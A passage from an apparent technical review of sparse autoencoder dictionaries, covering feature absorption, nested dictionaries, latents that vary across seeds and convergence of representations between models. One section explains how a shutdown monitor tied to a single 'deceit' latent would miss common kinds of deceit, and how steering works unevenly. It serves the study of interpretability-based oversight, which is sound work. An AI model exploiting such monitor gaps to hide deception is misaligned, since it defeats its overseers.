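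Under a heavy enough penalty, a dictionary may drop the specific concepts instead. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out where this happens when the penalty counts active latents. (They also call it absorption, though it is a different effect.) Say $k$ related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, are active together, and each departs from a shared fruit direction by $\alpha$. A latent for each costs $k\lambda$, while the shared direction alone costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $k\alpha^2$. The shared direction is therefore cheaper once

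$$\lambda > \alpha^2 \, \frac{k}{k - 1}$$

For three fruits and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.375. On synthetic data, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings tested. At least in this simple model, whether a dictionary contains "fruit" or "pear" depends on a constant the researcher picks.

### What an optimal dictionary can contain

Even if absorption beats one alternative, some third arrangement might beat both. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) asks what any optimal dictionary must look like, whatever the data. He keeps the usual loss and the rule that directions have length 1, but he drops the encoder and lets each latent take whatever non-negative activity is best on each input. In an optimal dictionary, no small change to these activities can lower the loss, which restricts how the latents can relate to one another.

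For two latents $A$ and $B$ that are both off on at least one input, the condition is

$$1 - \cos\theta \;\le\; \max_{A \text{ off}} \; \frac{z_B}{\text{mean}(z_B)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two latents' directions, $z_B$ is $B$'s activity on an input, and the mean is over all inputs. The maximum covers only the inputs on which $A$ is off. Roughly, the more the two directions differ, the more active $B$ has to be at some point without $A$. (The full condition treats all the other latents at once: their values of $1 - \cos\theta$ must form a weighted average of the activity patterns seen while $A$ is off.)

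Dorrell's example is "dog" and "labrador". Every labrador is a dog, so a labrador latent would never be active while the dog latent is off, which makes the right-hand side 0. The left-hand side is above 0 unless the two directions are identical. The pair therefore fails the condition at every angle, so no optimal dictionary contains a latent that is active only when another latent is active.

Absorption makes the condition hold. Suppose the specific concept occurs on 5% of inputs and its latent points halfway toward the general one, so that the left-hand side is $1 - 0.707$, or about 0.29. The general latent is now off whenever the specific one is active, and the specific latent's activity on those inputs is 20 times its mean, so the condition is easily met. The dog latent now in effect means "a dog whose kind has no latent of its own". Splitting the dog latent into one latent per breed works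 for the same reason, since mutually exclusive categories meet the condition when their directions are at right angles and some inputs belong to none of them.

If the dictionary has no latent for labradors, the optimal dog latent's direction must also include some of the labrador direction, even if the dog and labrador directions are at right angles in the network. This follows from a related condition on whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

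### Splitting without end

If a dictionary has unlimited room, the same penalty favors splitting until every input has its own latent. When an input activates two latents with different directions, a single latent pointing at that input can rebuild it with less total activity, because a straight line is shorter than a path that turns. The blue square at $(3, 2)$ needs a total activity of 5 with one latent for blue and one for square, but only $\sqrt{13}$, about 3.6, with its own latent.

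Inputs can share a latent only if they lie on the same ray, a half-line that starts at the decoder's bias. With a bias of zero, a stronger blue square at $(6, 4)$ lies on the same ray as $(3, 2)$, so it needs no new latent. Inputs less than $\lambda/2$ from the bias don't need a latent. When Dorrell trained a 30-latent dictionary on two-dimensional data in the shape of a cross, only four latents were ever active, one for each arm.

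The number of rays in the data therefore limits splitting in principle. Few sets of language-model activations are probably as tidy as a cross, and the limit for most of them may be close to one latent per input. A stronger penalty lowers the limit, because a new latent doesn't improve the dictionary once every input's error is small compared with $\lambda$. This agrees with the results for small networks in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, where the number of features levelled off only if the penalty was strong enough.

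Even a concept with a single direction may get two latents. Earlier work found that Gemma 2 dictionaries contain pairs of very active latents that point in opposite directions. Dorrell shows that using such a pair is optimal for any quantity that is at its minimum on fewer than half of the inputs. One latent covers values above a middle point, and the other covers values below it.

### Dictionaries on unfamiliar text

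Dorrell tested the conditions on a public dictionary of 24,576 latents, fitted to layer 8 of GPT-2 Small on English web pages. On similar text, none of the 14 million pairs among the 3,700 most active latents broke the pairwise condition. No pairs broke it on English Wikipedia either, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code.

New text can falsely suggest a hierarchy between latents that the dictionary never learned. On English pages, one latent responds to foreign words such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia, it is active so widely that an English grammar latent, for words like "as", is never active without it. In the English text, similar grammar latents are almost always active without the foreign-word latent, in one case 2,115 times out of 2,129. The hierarchy appears because the French text activates the foreign-word latent far outside its usual range.

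Applying the dictionary to other layers of the same network had a similar effect, producing 22 failing pairs at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4, but none at the neighbouring layers 7 and 9. Layer 4 is a severe test because the dictionary leaves 77% of the variance there unexplained, compared with 14% at its own layer.

The clean result on familiar text is weaker than it seems. A pair can pass if $B$ is active without $A$ on a single token, so the test rules out only near-perfect nesting. It also covers only the most frequently active latents. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary that meets them may still not be optimal. The failures on distant text are more useful, because counting them could give someone who relies on a dictionary an easy way to detect that it no longer fits its input.

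The theory describes an idealised dictionary. A real encoder computes all the activities in one step and can't always reach the best values, and many newer designs have no L1 penalty. Still, the dictionary with an absorption rate of 0.49 was a TopK type, so absorption also occurs outside the case that Dorrell analyses.

### Matryoshka dictionaries

If the training objective makes the holes, a different objective might prevent them. Bussmann and colleagues train several nested dictionaries at once and name the design after Russian nesting dolls. For Gemma 2 2B they used a dictionary of 65,536 latents in which the first 2,048 also form a dictionary by themselves, as do the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. Each must rebuild the activation without help from later latents. Leaving out a small auxiliary term, the loss is the sum of their errors:

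$$L(x) = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. A TopK-style rule takes care of sparsity.

The word "short" shows why this helps. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for S but none for "short". If the S latent is inactive, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing of $(1, 1)$ and its squared error is 2. If the S latent is active, the error is 1. A later latent for "short" can't reduce this error because the smallest dictionary doesn't include it, so training favors keeping the general latent active.

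The nested design mostly prevents absorption. With 40 latents active on an average input, the absorption rate fell from 0.49 for the ordinary dictionary to 0.05, and the number of latents needed per letter fell from three to one. The nested design was also considerably better at removing one concept while leaving others alone, such as removing gender from a classifier that had learned to associate nurses with women. A meta-SAE explained only 42% of the variance in the nested design's latent directions, compared with 55% for the ordinary design, which suggests that the nested design's latents share fewer components.

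Spelling is a rather odd concept to build a case on, but the same team also found absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A nested dictionary of 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue but also kept one for female names without such exceptions.

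The nested dictionary's drawbacks were modest. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the ordinary one, and took about 50% longer to train. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on synthetic data with known features, similarly found that nested dictionaries matched the true features best despite poor reconstruction. The advantage may not be universal, since Bussmann and colleagues found no clear difference between the designs on models trained only to play chess or Othello.

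*SAEBench* found that larger dictionaries without a built-in hierarchy generally rebuild activations better but can be worse at isolating concepts. Nested dictionaries improved or held steady on almost every measure as they grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents.

However, the results depend on the nested sizes, which the researchers choose. Absorption got worse with three nested dictionaries instead of five. With ten, it fell slightly, but the latents became harder to interpret. An ordinary dictionary drops general concepts because its objective doesn't reward keeping them. A nested dictionary's objective does, which makes it better for finding general concepts, but its levels may not match how the network itself organizes them.

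### Splits as evidence about the network

In the four-feature experiment, the general feature was present whenever the specific one was, but its latent did not fire in those cases. A network that has the general concept can therefore produce a dictionary full of holes and splits. A network that has only the narrow concepts presumably can too, so a split latent is very weak evidence of which kind of network produced it.

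The narrow latents can also mislead. If a wide enough dictionary gives a latent to every ray of data, finding a latent for "short" doesn't establish that the network treats "short" as a unit. Interventions are much better evidence of how the network computes its answer. For example, stripping the S component from latent 1085 removed the latent's effect on the spelling.

Researchers may still be able to learn something about the network from the pattern of absorption. In the four-feature experiment, the general latent's encoder direction had a negative component of the specific feature, and the specific latent's decoder direction contained the general one. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for this asymmetry to find which concepts are nested in the model, but warn that it could have other causes.

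### What a goal tied to one latent would miss

Suppose a developer shuts a model down whenever a latent for deceit becomes active. Absorption, like splitting, leaves the network unchanged, but the developer's rule would then cover only the kinds of deceit that don't have their own latents. In Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries, the concepts with their own latents were mostly those that appeared often in the training text. If the same is true of kinds of deceit, the rule would tend to miss familiar ones, such as flattery or false excuses, and catch unusual ones. This is an extrapolation from spelling and girls' names, but absorption requires only a general concept, a specific concept within it and a sparsity penalty.

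Researchers usually check a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most, but these never include the cases it misses. Finding those cases requires labelled examples of the concept, including ones the latent ignores. A developer with such examples can fit a probe, and in the first-letter task the probes outperformed every latent.

Someone who has only the dictionary may have an easy way to repair this. In the four-feature experiment, the general latent's decoder direction stayed correct, and the missed cases came from the encoder. A monitor could therefore project the activation onto the decoder direction instead of checking whether the latent is on. For "short" this gives $(1, 1) \cdot (1, 0) = 1$, the same as for any other S word. Real concept directions overlap, so the reading would be noisier than in this example, and the developer would still need some labelled cases to check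 it.

Control through a single latent is similarly patchy. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma reported for a word by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. In the best dictionaries this worked fairly well on average, but it worked completely on some words and not at all on others. It also worked better in dictionaries with 16,000 latents than in those with 65,000. A developer who tried to suppress deceit this way might succeed in one context and have no effect in another, and a larger dictionary could make this worse.

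## Which features recur in a second dictionary and a second model

If a researcher fits one dictionary to each of two language models, half the latents in one may have no counterpart in the other. The models may have learned different features, but two dictionaries fitted to the same model might differ just as much. Testing universality, the claim that independently trained networks learn the same features, therefore requires knowing how much dictionaries fitted to the same model differ.

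### One network, two seeds

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. On Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, two dictionaries of 131,000 latents each shared only about 30% of their latents. On Pythia 160M, a much smaller research model, two dictionaries of about 33,000 latents each shared 42%.

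The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so comparing two dictionaries means pairing their latents first. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both runs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Pairing each latent with its nearest neighbour instead gave almost the same result.

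The type of dictionary mattered much more, and dictionaries with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. The overlap also fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents were active at once, and it rose with longer training. Leask and colleagues found close matches for 94% of latents in GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size. Their dictionaries were smaller and used ReLU, which probably explains much of the gap between their results and these.

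Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of latents found in just one. Among nine dictionaries trained on Pythia 160M with different random seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents are good by the usual standards. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity on other text with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in another dictionary responds to stray characters inside longer words.

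*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5 million to 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. For a TopK-style design, reconstruction at 5 million was close to the reference, but only 2.2% of the latents passed the same strict test for being shared. At 50 million, 28.9% passed. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct activations about equally well with mostly different latents.

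Even these shares may overstate how many features recur. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries. That would be unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights, and runs with different seeds would presumably agree less. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope. They learned from Google DeepMind's team that every dictionary in that collection started from one seed, and they suspect that this helped other researchers match latents between neighbouring layers.

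### Stable and unstable latents

An overall share doesn't tell anyone which latents to trust. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated this for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries with different seeds, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. They then chose one dictionary as the anchor. For each anchor latent $i$, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. If that number is $X_i$, the estimated chance that the latent reappears in a new dictionary is

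$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{95}$$

The average was about 0.75. This isn't comparable with the 30% for Llama, because the test ignores encoder directions and the dictionaries are much smaller. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent *stable* if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and *unstable* if it is at most 0.05. The shares depend heavily on the design of the dictionary:

| Design | Latents active per input | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
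|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

JumpReLU learns a separate activity threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. All four dictionaries describe the same layer of the same network, so the difference between 0.3% and 9.8% comes from their design. The ReLU dictionary gains stability but leaves more of the activations unexplained.

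To compare how much stable and unstable latents matter, the team switched some of each off in the standard TopK dictionary. Unstable latents are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the team removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still barely changed the reconstruction, while removing the stable ones made it much worse. The pattern was the same when the team fed the reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured its next-token predictions.

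A likely reason is that the training loss only weakly constrains directions that contribute little to the reconstruction. Training strongly favors a latent that removes a lot of error in every run, but when a latent removes almost none, many slightly different ones would do about as well, and the random seed determines which one appears. Gerasimov and colleagues tested something close to this by changing the loss to give more weight to directions in which activations vary little. Instability fell, but reconstruction got considerably worse.

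Unstable latents also tend to respond to spelling. A typical unstable latent is described as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", and a typical stable one as "the phrase 'so as to'". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of the descriptions of stable ones. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy on 100 cases.

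Unstable latents may still matter, because these tests average over ordinary web text. A latent for an obscure poison would hardly affect the total error there, however well it worked. A concept that matters only in rare situations could therefore easily end up in the unstable group.

As the team increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. When they repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, the stable share collapsed, but automatic descriptions of its latents could still score well. Recurrence is therefore better evidence that a latent reflects learned structure than a convincing description is.

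### Two dictionaries for one plane

An unstable latent might be noise, or it might be one of several equally good ways to describe the same region of activation space. Colour makes a good toy example. Suppose a network places six hues around a circle in a plane:

- red at $(1, 0)$
- yellow at $(0.5, 0.87)$
- green at $(-0.5, 0.87)$
- cyan at $(-1, 0)$
- blue at $(-0.5, -0.87)$
- magenta at $(0.5, -0.87)$

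One seed produces a dictionary with latents for red, green and blue. It rebuilds yellow as red plus green, since $(1, 0) + (-0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87)$, and does the same for cyan and magenta with the other pairs. Another seed produces latents for yellow, cyan and magenta, and rebuilds red as yellow plus magenta. If each latent can take the best-fitting non-negative activity, both dictionaries reconstruct all six hues perfectly. Each uses one latent for three of the hues and two for the other three, so both have a total activity of $3 \times 1 + 3 \times 2 = 9$ and the same loss.

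Training that has reached one dictionary will not drift to the other, because the positions between them have a higher loss. Halfway through the turn, total activity is about 10.4.

The closest latents to red in the second dictionary are yellow and magenta, each with a cosine of 0.5, which is below the threshold of 0.7. The same holds for green and blue, so the two dictionaries share no latents, even though they span the same plane.

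If someone moves a monitor from the red latent to its nearest match in the new dictionary, yellow, the monitor will respond to green as strongly as to red. The old direction is still easy to express in the new dictionary, as yellow plus magenta. Projecting the reconstructed activation onto that sum gives 1 for red, 0.5 each for yellow and magenta, and negative values for the rest.

Gerasimov and colleagues built a larger version of this, with artificial activations in 32 dimensions made from 100 known features. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was similar across seeds.

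In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable latents also captured the unstable latents of other dictionaries well. A classifier trained on one dictionary to recognise unstable latents by their directions worked nearly as well on another, with an F1 score of roughly 0.7.

But this shared region is still large. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate that the unstable latents occupy about 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of 768, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable ones. A random subspace of 450 to 500 dimensions would capture about 60% of the squared length of a random direction, so some of the overlap is expected by chance. They also say that their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises from a choice of axes.

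### Comparing the dictionaries of two models

Two models' activations usually have different numbers of dimensions, so their latents can't be compared by cosine similarity. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired latents by activity instead. They ran the same text through both models and matched each latent in one dictionary with the most correlated latent in the other. Then they dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. Typically, about 20% of the pairs remained.

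They compared the decoder directions of the remaining pairs with two measures. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds linear combinations of each space's coordinates that correlate across the paired latents, and averages the strongest correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between latents within each dictionary, to test whether latents that are far apart in one have counterparts that are far apart in the other. Rotating one space changes neither measure. As a baseline, they shuffled the pairs at random and recomputed both scores.

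Between middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs, and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Both scores are far above chance, but RSA, which compares the distances within each space, shows only a weak resemblance. SVCCA allows each space to be stretched as well as rotated, so its score can be high even when the distances are quite different.

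Some groups of related latents matched better than others. Between two small Pythia models, 24 latents for emotions scored 0.83 on SVCCA and 32 for countries scored 0.72, with random baselines of about 0.15. Between Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, the latents for countries scored 0.39 against a baseline of 0.17, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Earlier work distinguishes *strong universality*, in which models trained in similar ways develop the same features, from *weak universality*, in which they share general principles but differ in the details. For dictionaries, strong universality would mean that the latents are the same. Lan and colleagues claim only something close to the weak form, that the latents of different models have similar arrangements.

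Their own tests with different seeds show how hard it is to judge even this claim. Two dictionaries for the same layer of Pythia 70M had an average SVCCA score of only 0.376. The team attributes this to limited training, on about 1% as much data as the public dictionaries used. For a one-layer model trained on children's stories, two seeds scored 0.94. To interpret the 0.70 for the two Gemma models, we would want the score for two seeds of one Gemma model. The Pythia and children's-story scores are too far apart to substitute for it.

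The models in each pair also came from one developer and shared a tokenizer, which the method requires. Two Gemma models might resemble each other because Google trained them in similar ways.

### One dictionary for four model families

Later work avoids the tokenizer problem by aligning stretches of text instead of tokens. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries fitted jointly to several models. They trained one on 100 million aligned pairs of activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to find differences between the models.

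To find features that models share, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary for Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, four models of about a billion parameters each from different developers. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent is meant to stand for the same thing in all four. The training loss encourages this by requiring the latent activities computed from one model to rebuild the activations of the others. During half of the training, a single randomly chosen model determines which latents are active, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is available.

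The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. When the 128 active latents were selected separately for each model, an average of about 59 were the same in all four. The median correlation of a latent's activity between models was 0.785, 1.8 times as high as for separately trained dictionaries matched afterwards.

The training loss rewards much of this agreement, as Ognev and colleagues acknowledge, so a better test is to attach new models to the finished dictionary. They froze the shared latents and trained only a new encoder and decoder for a model that had not been used to build the dictionary. In four trials, each leaving out a different one of the original models, the left-out model's reconstruction was on average 97.9% as good as with its own dictionary. Reconstruction for Hunyuan 1.8B, a model from another developer, was slightly better with the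 shared dictionary than with its own.

Still, the new encoder learns to activate the same latents that were active for the original models. This is similar to fitting thousands of probes at once, using the old models' latents as labels. Success shows that the new model's activations contain the same information in a form that a simple encoder can read, but not that the model itself divides that information into the same units.

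The evidence that different models use these features in the same way is weaker. Ognev and colleagues scored how well each labelled latent matched its inputs and how strongly it affected the model's outputs. Between models, the scores correlated at 0.52 and 0.48 on average. In their examples, steering the same latent pushed every model toward the same concept, but steering latents that only detected particular tokens had no such effect.

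The search for more abstract concepts was also less successful than one would expect from the averages. The team used matched pairs of texts to test 13 families of concepts from earlier interpretability work, and required a latent to respond in all four models. Most candidates failed this test. One that passed tracks favourable or unfavourable evaluation in two languages. A similar search for a shared honesty latent would probably fail.

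The latents in a shared dictionary can also depend on the training seed. Three training runs differed by at most 0.003 in explained variance, but Ghosh and colleagues found that dictionaries with similar reconstruction can have very different latents.

### Latent, subspace or arrangement

In a frozen network, a goal can be tied to a single latent if that latent reappears in dictionaries trained from different seeds. An owner can check this by training several dictionaries, then reuse their latents to build a more stable one. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and had far fewer unstable latents.

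A latent that recurs may still not cover its whole concept. Absorption leaves a gap in a latent for words starting with S, and this gap lowers the loss whatever the seed, so the same gap could well appear in every run.

A subspace survives some changes of dictionary that individual latents do not, but it identifies a concept less precisely. The colour plane is the same in both toy dictionaries, yet knowing the plane isn't enough to work out which direction in it is red. To recover red, the owner needs either its old direction or some labelled examples, and he would need many more examples in a region of several hundred dimensions. If the network hasn't changed, it is still by far the simplest to keep the old direction.

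A direction found in one network is useless in another, and a similar arrangement of concepts is not enough to find its replacement. Rotating the colour circle by 60 degrees keeps every distance between hues the same but moves red to yellow. A real arrangement is less symmetrical, so it would rule out more of the wrong matches, but the RSA score of 0.195 suggests that distances alone are a poor guide. Lan and colleagues needed shared text to pair their latents, and Ognev and colleagues needed it to attach a new model. Moving a pointer to another network likewise requires inputs that both networks can process, including enough examples of the concept to check that the pointer still identifies them.

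## Whether representations converge as models grow

Developers usually replace a model with a more capable one. If networks become more alike as they become more capable, each replacement should be easier than the last, and a goal tied to a concept in one model might need little adjustment in the next.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case that representations converge as models grow, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They hypothesise that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, pictures and text are shadows of the same world. The idea is related to the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it concerns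 the geometry of activations rather than human concepts.

### Counting shared neighbours

Activations from two networks have different axes, so Huh and colleagues compared neighbourhoods instead. They ran pictures through a vision model and the pictures' captions through a language model. Then they checked whether pictures that lie close together in one network have captions that lie close together in the other. For $n$ pairs, let $A_i$ be the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in the first network and $B_i$ the same set in the second. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

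$$S = \frac{|A_1 \cap B_1| + |A_2 \cap B_2| + \dots + |A_n \cap B_n|}{n\,k}$$

In a simple example with five items and $k = 2$, each network places the items along a single line. The language model has the cat at 0, the dog at 1, the horse at 3, the car at 7 and the bus at 8. The vision model has the dog at 0, the cat at 1, the horse at 4, the bus at 6 and the car at 9.

| Item | Nearest two, language model | Nearest two, vision model | Shared |
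|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, horse | dog, horse | 2 |
| Dog | cat, horse | cat, horse | 2 |
| Horse | dog, cat | bus, cat | 1 |
| Car | bus, horse | bus, horse | 2 |
| Bus | car, horse | horse, car | 2 |

Nine of the ten neighbours match, so the score is 0.9. Two unrelated networks would score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is 0.5 here, so five items are far too few for a real test. The score also doesn't measure how far apart the items are. If the language model placed both vehicles 100 units further from the animals, every entry in the table would stay the same.

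### The trend with capability

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. Models that did well on a range of visual tasks had similar neighbourhoods, while weak models differed more. They then compared language models with vision models, using pictures and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods resembled those of the vision models, and the relationship was nearly linear.

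The highest scores in that comparison were about 0.16. With ten neighbours per item, the number used in later replications, this means a picture and its caption share between one and two neighbours on average. Chance would give about 0.01 for 1,024 pairs, so the resemblance is real, but most neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this mismatch is noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, if one exists. Networks also tend toward simple solutions, which leaves fewer ways for them to differ.

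They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world, in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption. Some networks learn by telling pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. Such a network does best when the inner product of two activations equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the two observations:

$$\text{PMI}(a, b) = \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

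If cats and dogs appear together four times as often as they would by chance, their PMI is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Since pictures and captions match one to one in this world, the PMI is the same for both, and a network trained on either learns the same inner products.

Inner products determine distances, so the argument predicts that distances between things will match across networks, as well as which things are neighbours. However, real captions leave out most of a picture, and some ideas, such as a belief in free speech, can't be fully conveyed in a picture. Huh and colleagues therefore expect convergence only up to a limit set by the information that the two sources share. In a small test, longer captions brought language models' representations closer to those of vision models.

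### Scores that rise with size alone

Other reports of convergence use measures that compare all the inner products or distances at once. A common one is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how closely two networks agree on the inner products between all pairs of inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that such scores can rise with a network's size even when the representations have nothing in common.

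One cause is width, the number of dimensions in an activation. With a limited number of inputs, any two unrelated coordinates have some small covariance by accident. For independent activations with unit variance in every direction, the squares of these accidental covariances add up, on average, to

$$\frac{d_x \, d_y}{n - 1}$$

where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the two widths. With 100 dimensions in each network and 1,001 inputs, the sum is 10. CKA divides it by a term that is about 100 in this case, which gives a score near 0.1 for networks with no relation at all. Doubling both widths quadruples the sum but only about doubles the divisor, so the score nearly doubles too. The comparisons of vision and language models had up to eight times as many dimensions as inputs.

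Depth has a separate effect. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing two 12-layer networks gives 144 chances of a lucky match, and comparing two 32-layer networks gives 1,024. The highest score tends to rise with the number of comparisons, so deeper networks get higher scores.

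Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They reassign the captions to the pictures at random, which destroys any real relationship but keeps the widths and the number of inputs, and compute the score again. After a few hundred shuffles they take a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure whose maximum is 1, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

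With a threshold of 0.30, a raw score of 0.40 becomes $0.10 / 0.70$, or 0.14, and a raw score of 0.25 becomes 0. To correct for depth, they apply the same shuffle to every layer of one network and again pick the best match, so the baseline's best match is chosen from as many comparisons as the real one.

They then repeated the comparison of language and vision models on 204 pairs. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of points fits another after rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. The neighbour score's chance level for a single pair of layers, $k/(n-1)$, doesn't depend on width.

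A version of CKA restricted to nearby points showed no alignment after calibration. So the networks increasingly place the same items near each other, but apparently not at the same distances. Gröger and colleagues named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. They present it as a refinement, since networks with all the same distances would also have the same neighbours.

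A correlation of 0.45 is still compatible with a weak global trend. The language models tested, from the LLaMA, OpenLLaMA and BLOOM families, are also old, and the pattern may not hold for much larger ones. The pattern did extend to video, where larger video models shared more neighbours with language models and calibrated CKA again showed no trend.

### Is the agreement only local?

Unlike the neighbour score, the measures that lost their trend cover the whole space instead of small neighbourhoods, and they use distances instead of only which points are neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences with a measure that covers the whole space but ignores distances.

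Their measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. In the five-item example, the language model's tree links cat to dog, dog to horse, horse to car, and car to bus. The vision model's tree links cat to dog, cat to horse, horse to bus, and car to bus. Two of the four links match, so the overlap is 0.5.

On the same 204 pairs of models, the overlap between trees rose with capability much as the neighbour score did, and after calibration it was above chance for every pair. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. But the tree measure is itself partly local, because the link from any item to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the tree, and such links make up at least half of it. This may partly explain the near-perfect rank correlation of 0.968 between the two scores. The tree result is therefore weak evidence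 that the models' large-scale layouts agree.

Their other result supports Gröger and colleagues. They kept the shared neighbours and links but gave each a weight that falls as the two networks disagree about its length:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

$D_X$ and $D_Y$ are a pair's distances in the two networks, rescaled to be comparable, and $\tau$ here sets how quickly the pair's weight falls as those distances diverge. A pair whose distances differ by 10% gets a weight of 0.91 at $\tau = 1$, 0.39 at $\tau = 0.1$ and almost zero at $\tau = 0.01$. On average, the neighbour score kept 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its value at these settings, and the tree overlap kept nearly the same shares.

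Part of that fall is built into the formula, as You and colleagues grant. But in spaces with thousands of dimensions, most distances are similar, so a disagreement of around 10% can be the difference between a close neighbour and a distant one. More importantly, the rise with capability flattened as the researchers required closer agreement. More capable models shared more neighbours, but there was much less evidence that they were coming to agree on distances.

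### Networks that predict the effects of actions

An agent needs to know what its actions will do, and captioned photographs contain little information about that. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied small world models, networks that predict the next state of an environment from its recent states and the chosen action. Each model had a frozen vision network, which turned camera images into features, and a six-layer predictor trained on those features. The study compared models with different vision networks on five simulated tasks, such as navigating a maze or pushing an object.

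On most tasks, the predictors built on three families of vision transformers grew more alike during training, as measured by shared neighbours. Their similarity usually dropped when the features first passed through a barely trained predictor, then often recovered with training, so they didn't simply inherit it from their vision networks. A predictor built on ResNet, an older convolutional network, stayed different throughout. Li and colleagues attribute this to architecture, but the ResNet model was also the worst planner on four of the five tasks, so its poor performance could also explain the difference. Longer training didn't steadily increase similarity. By epoch 50, some scores had risen, while others had fallen or levelled off.

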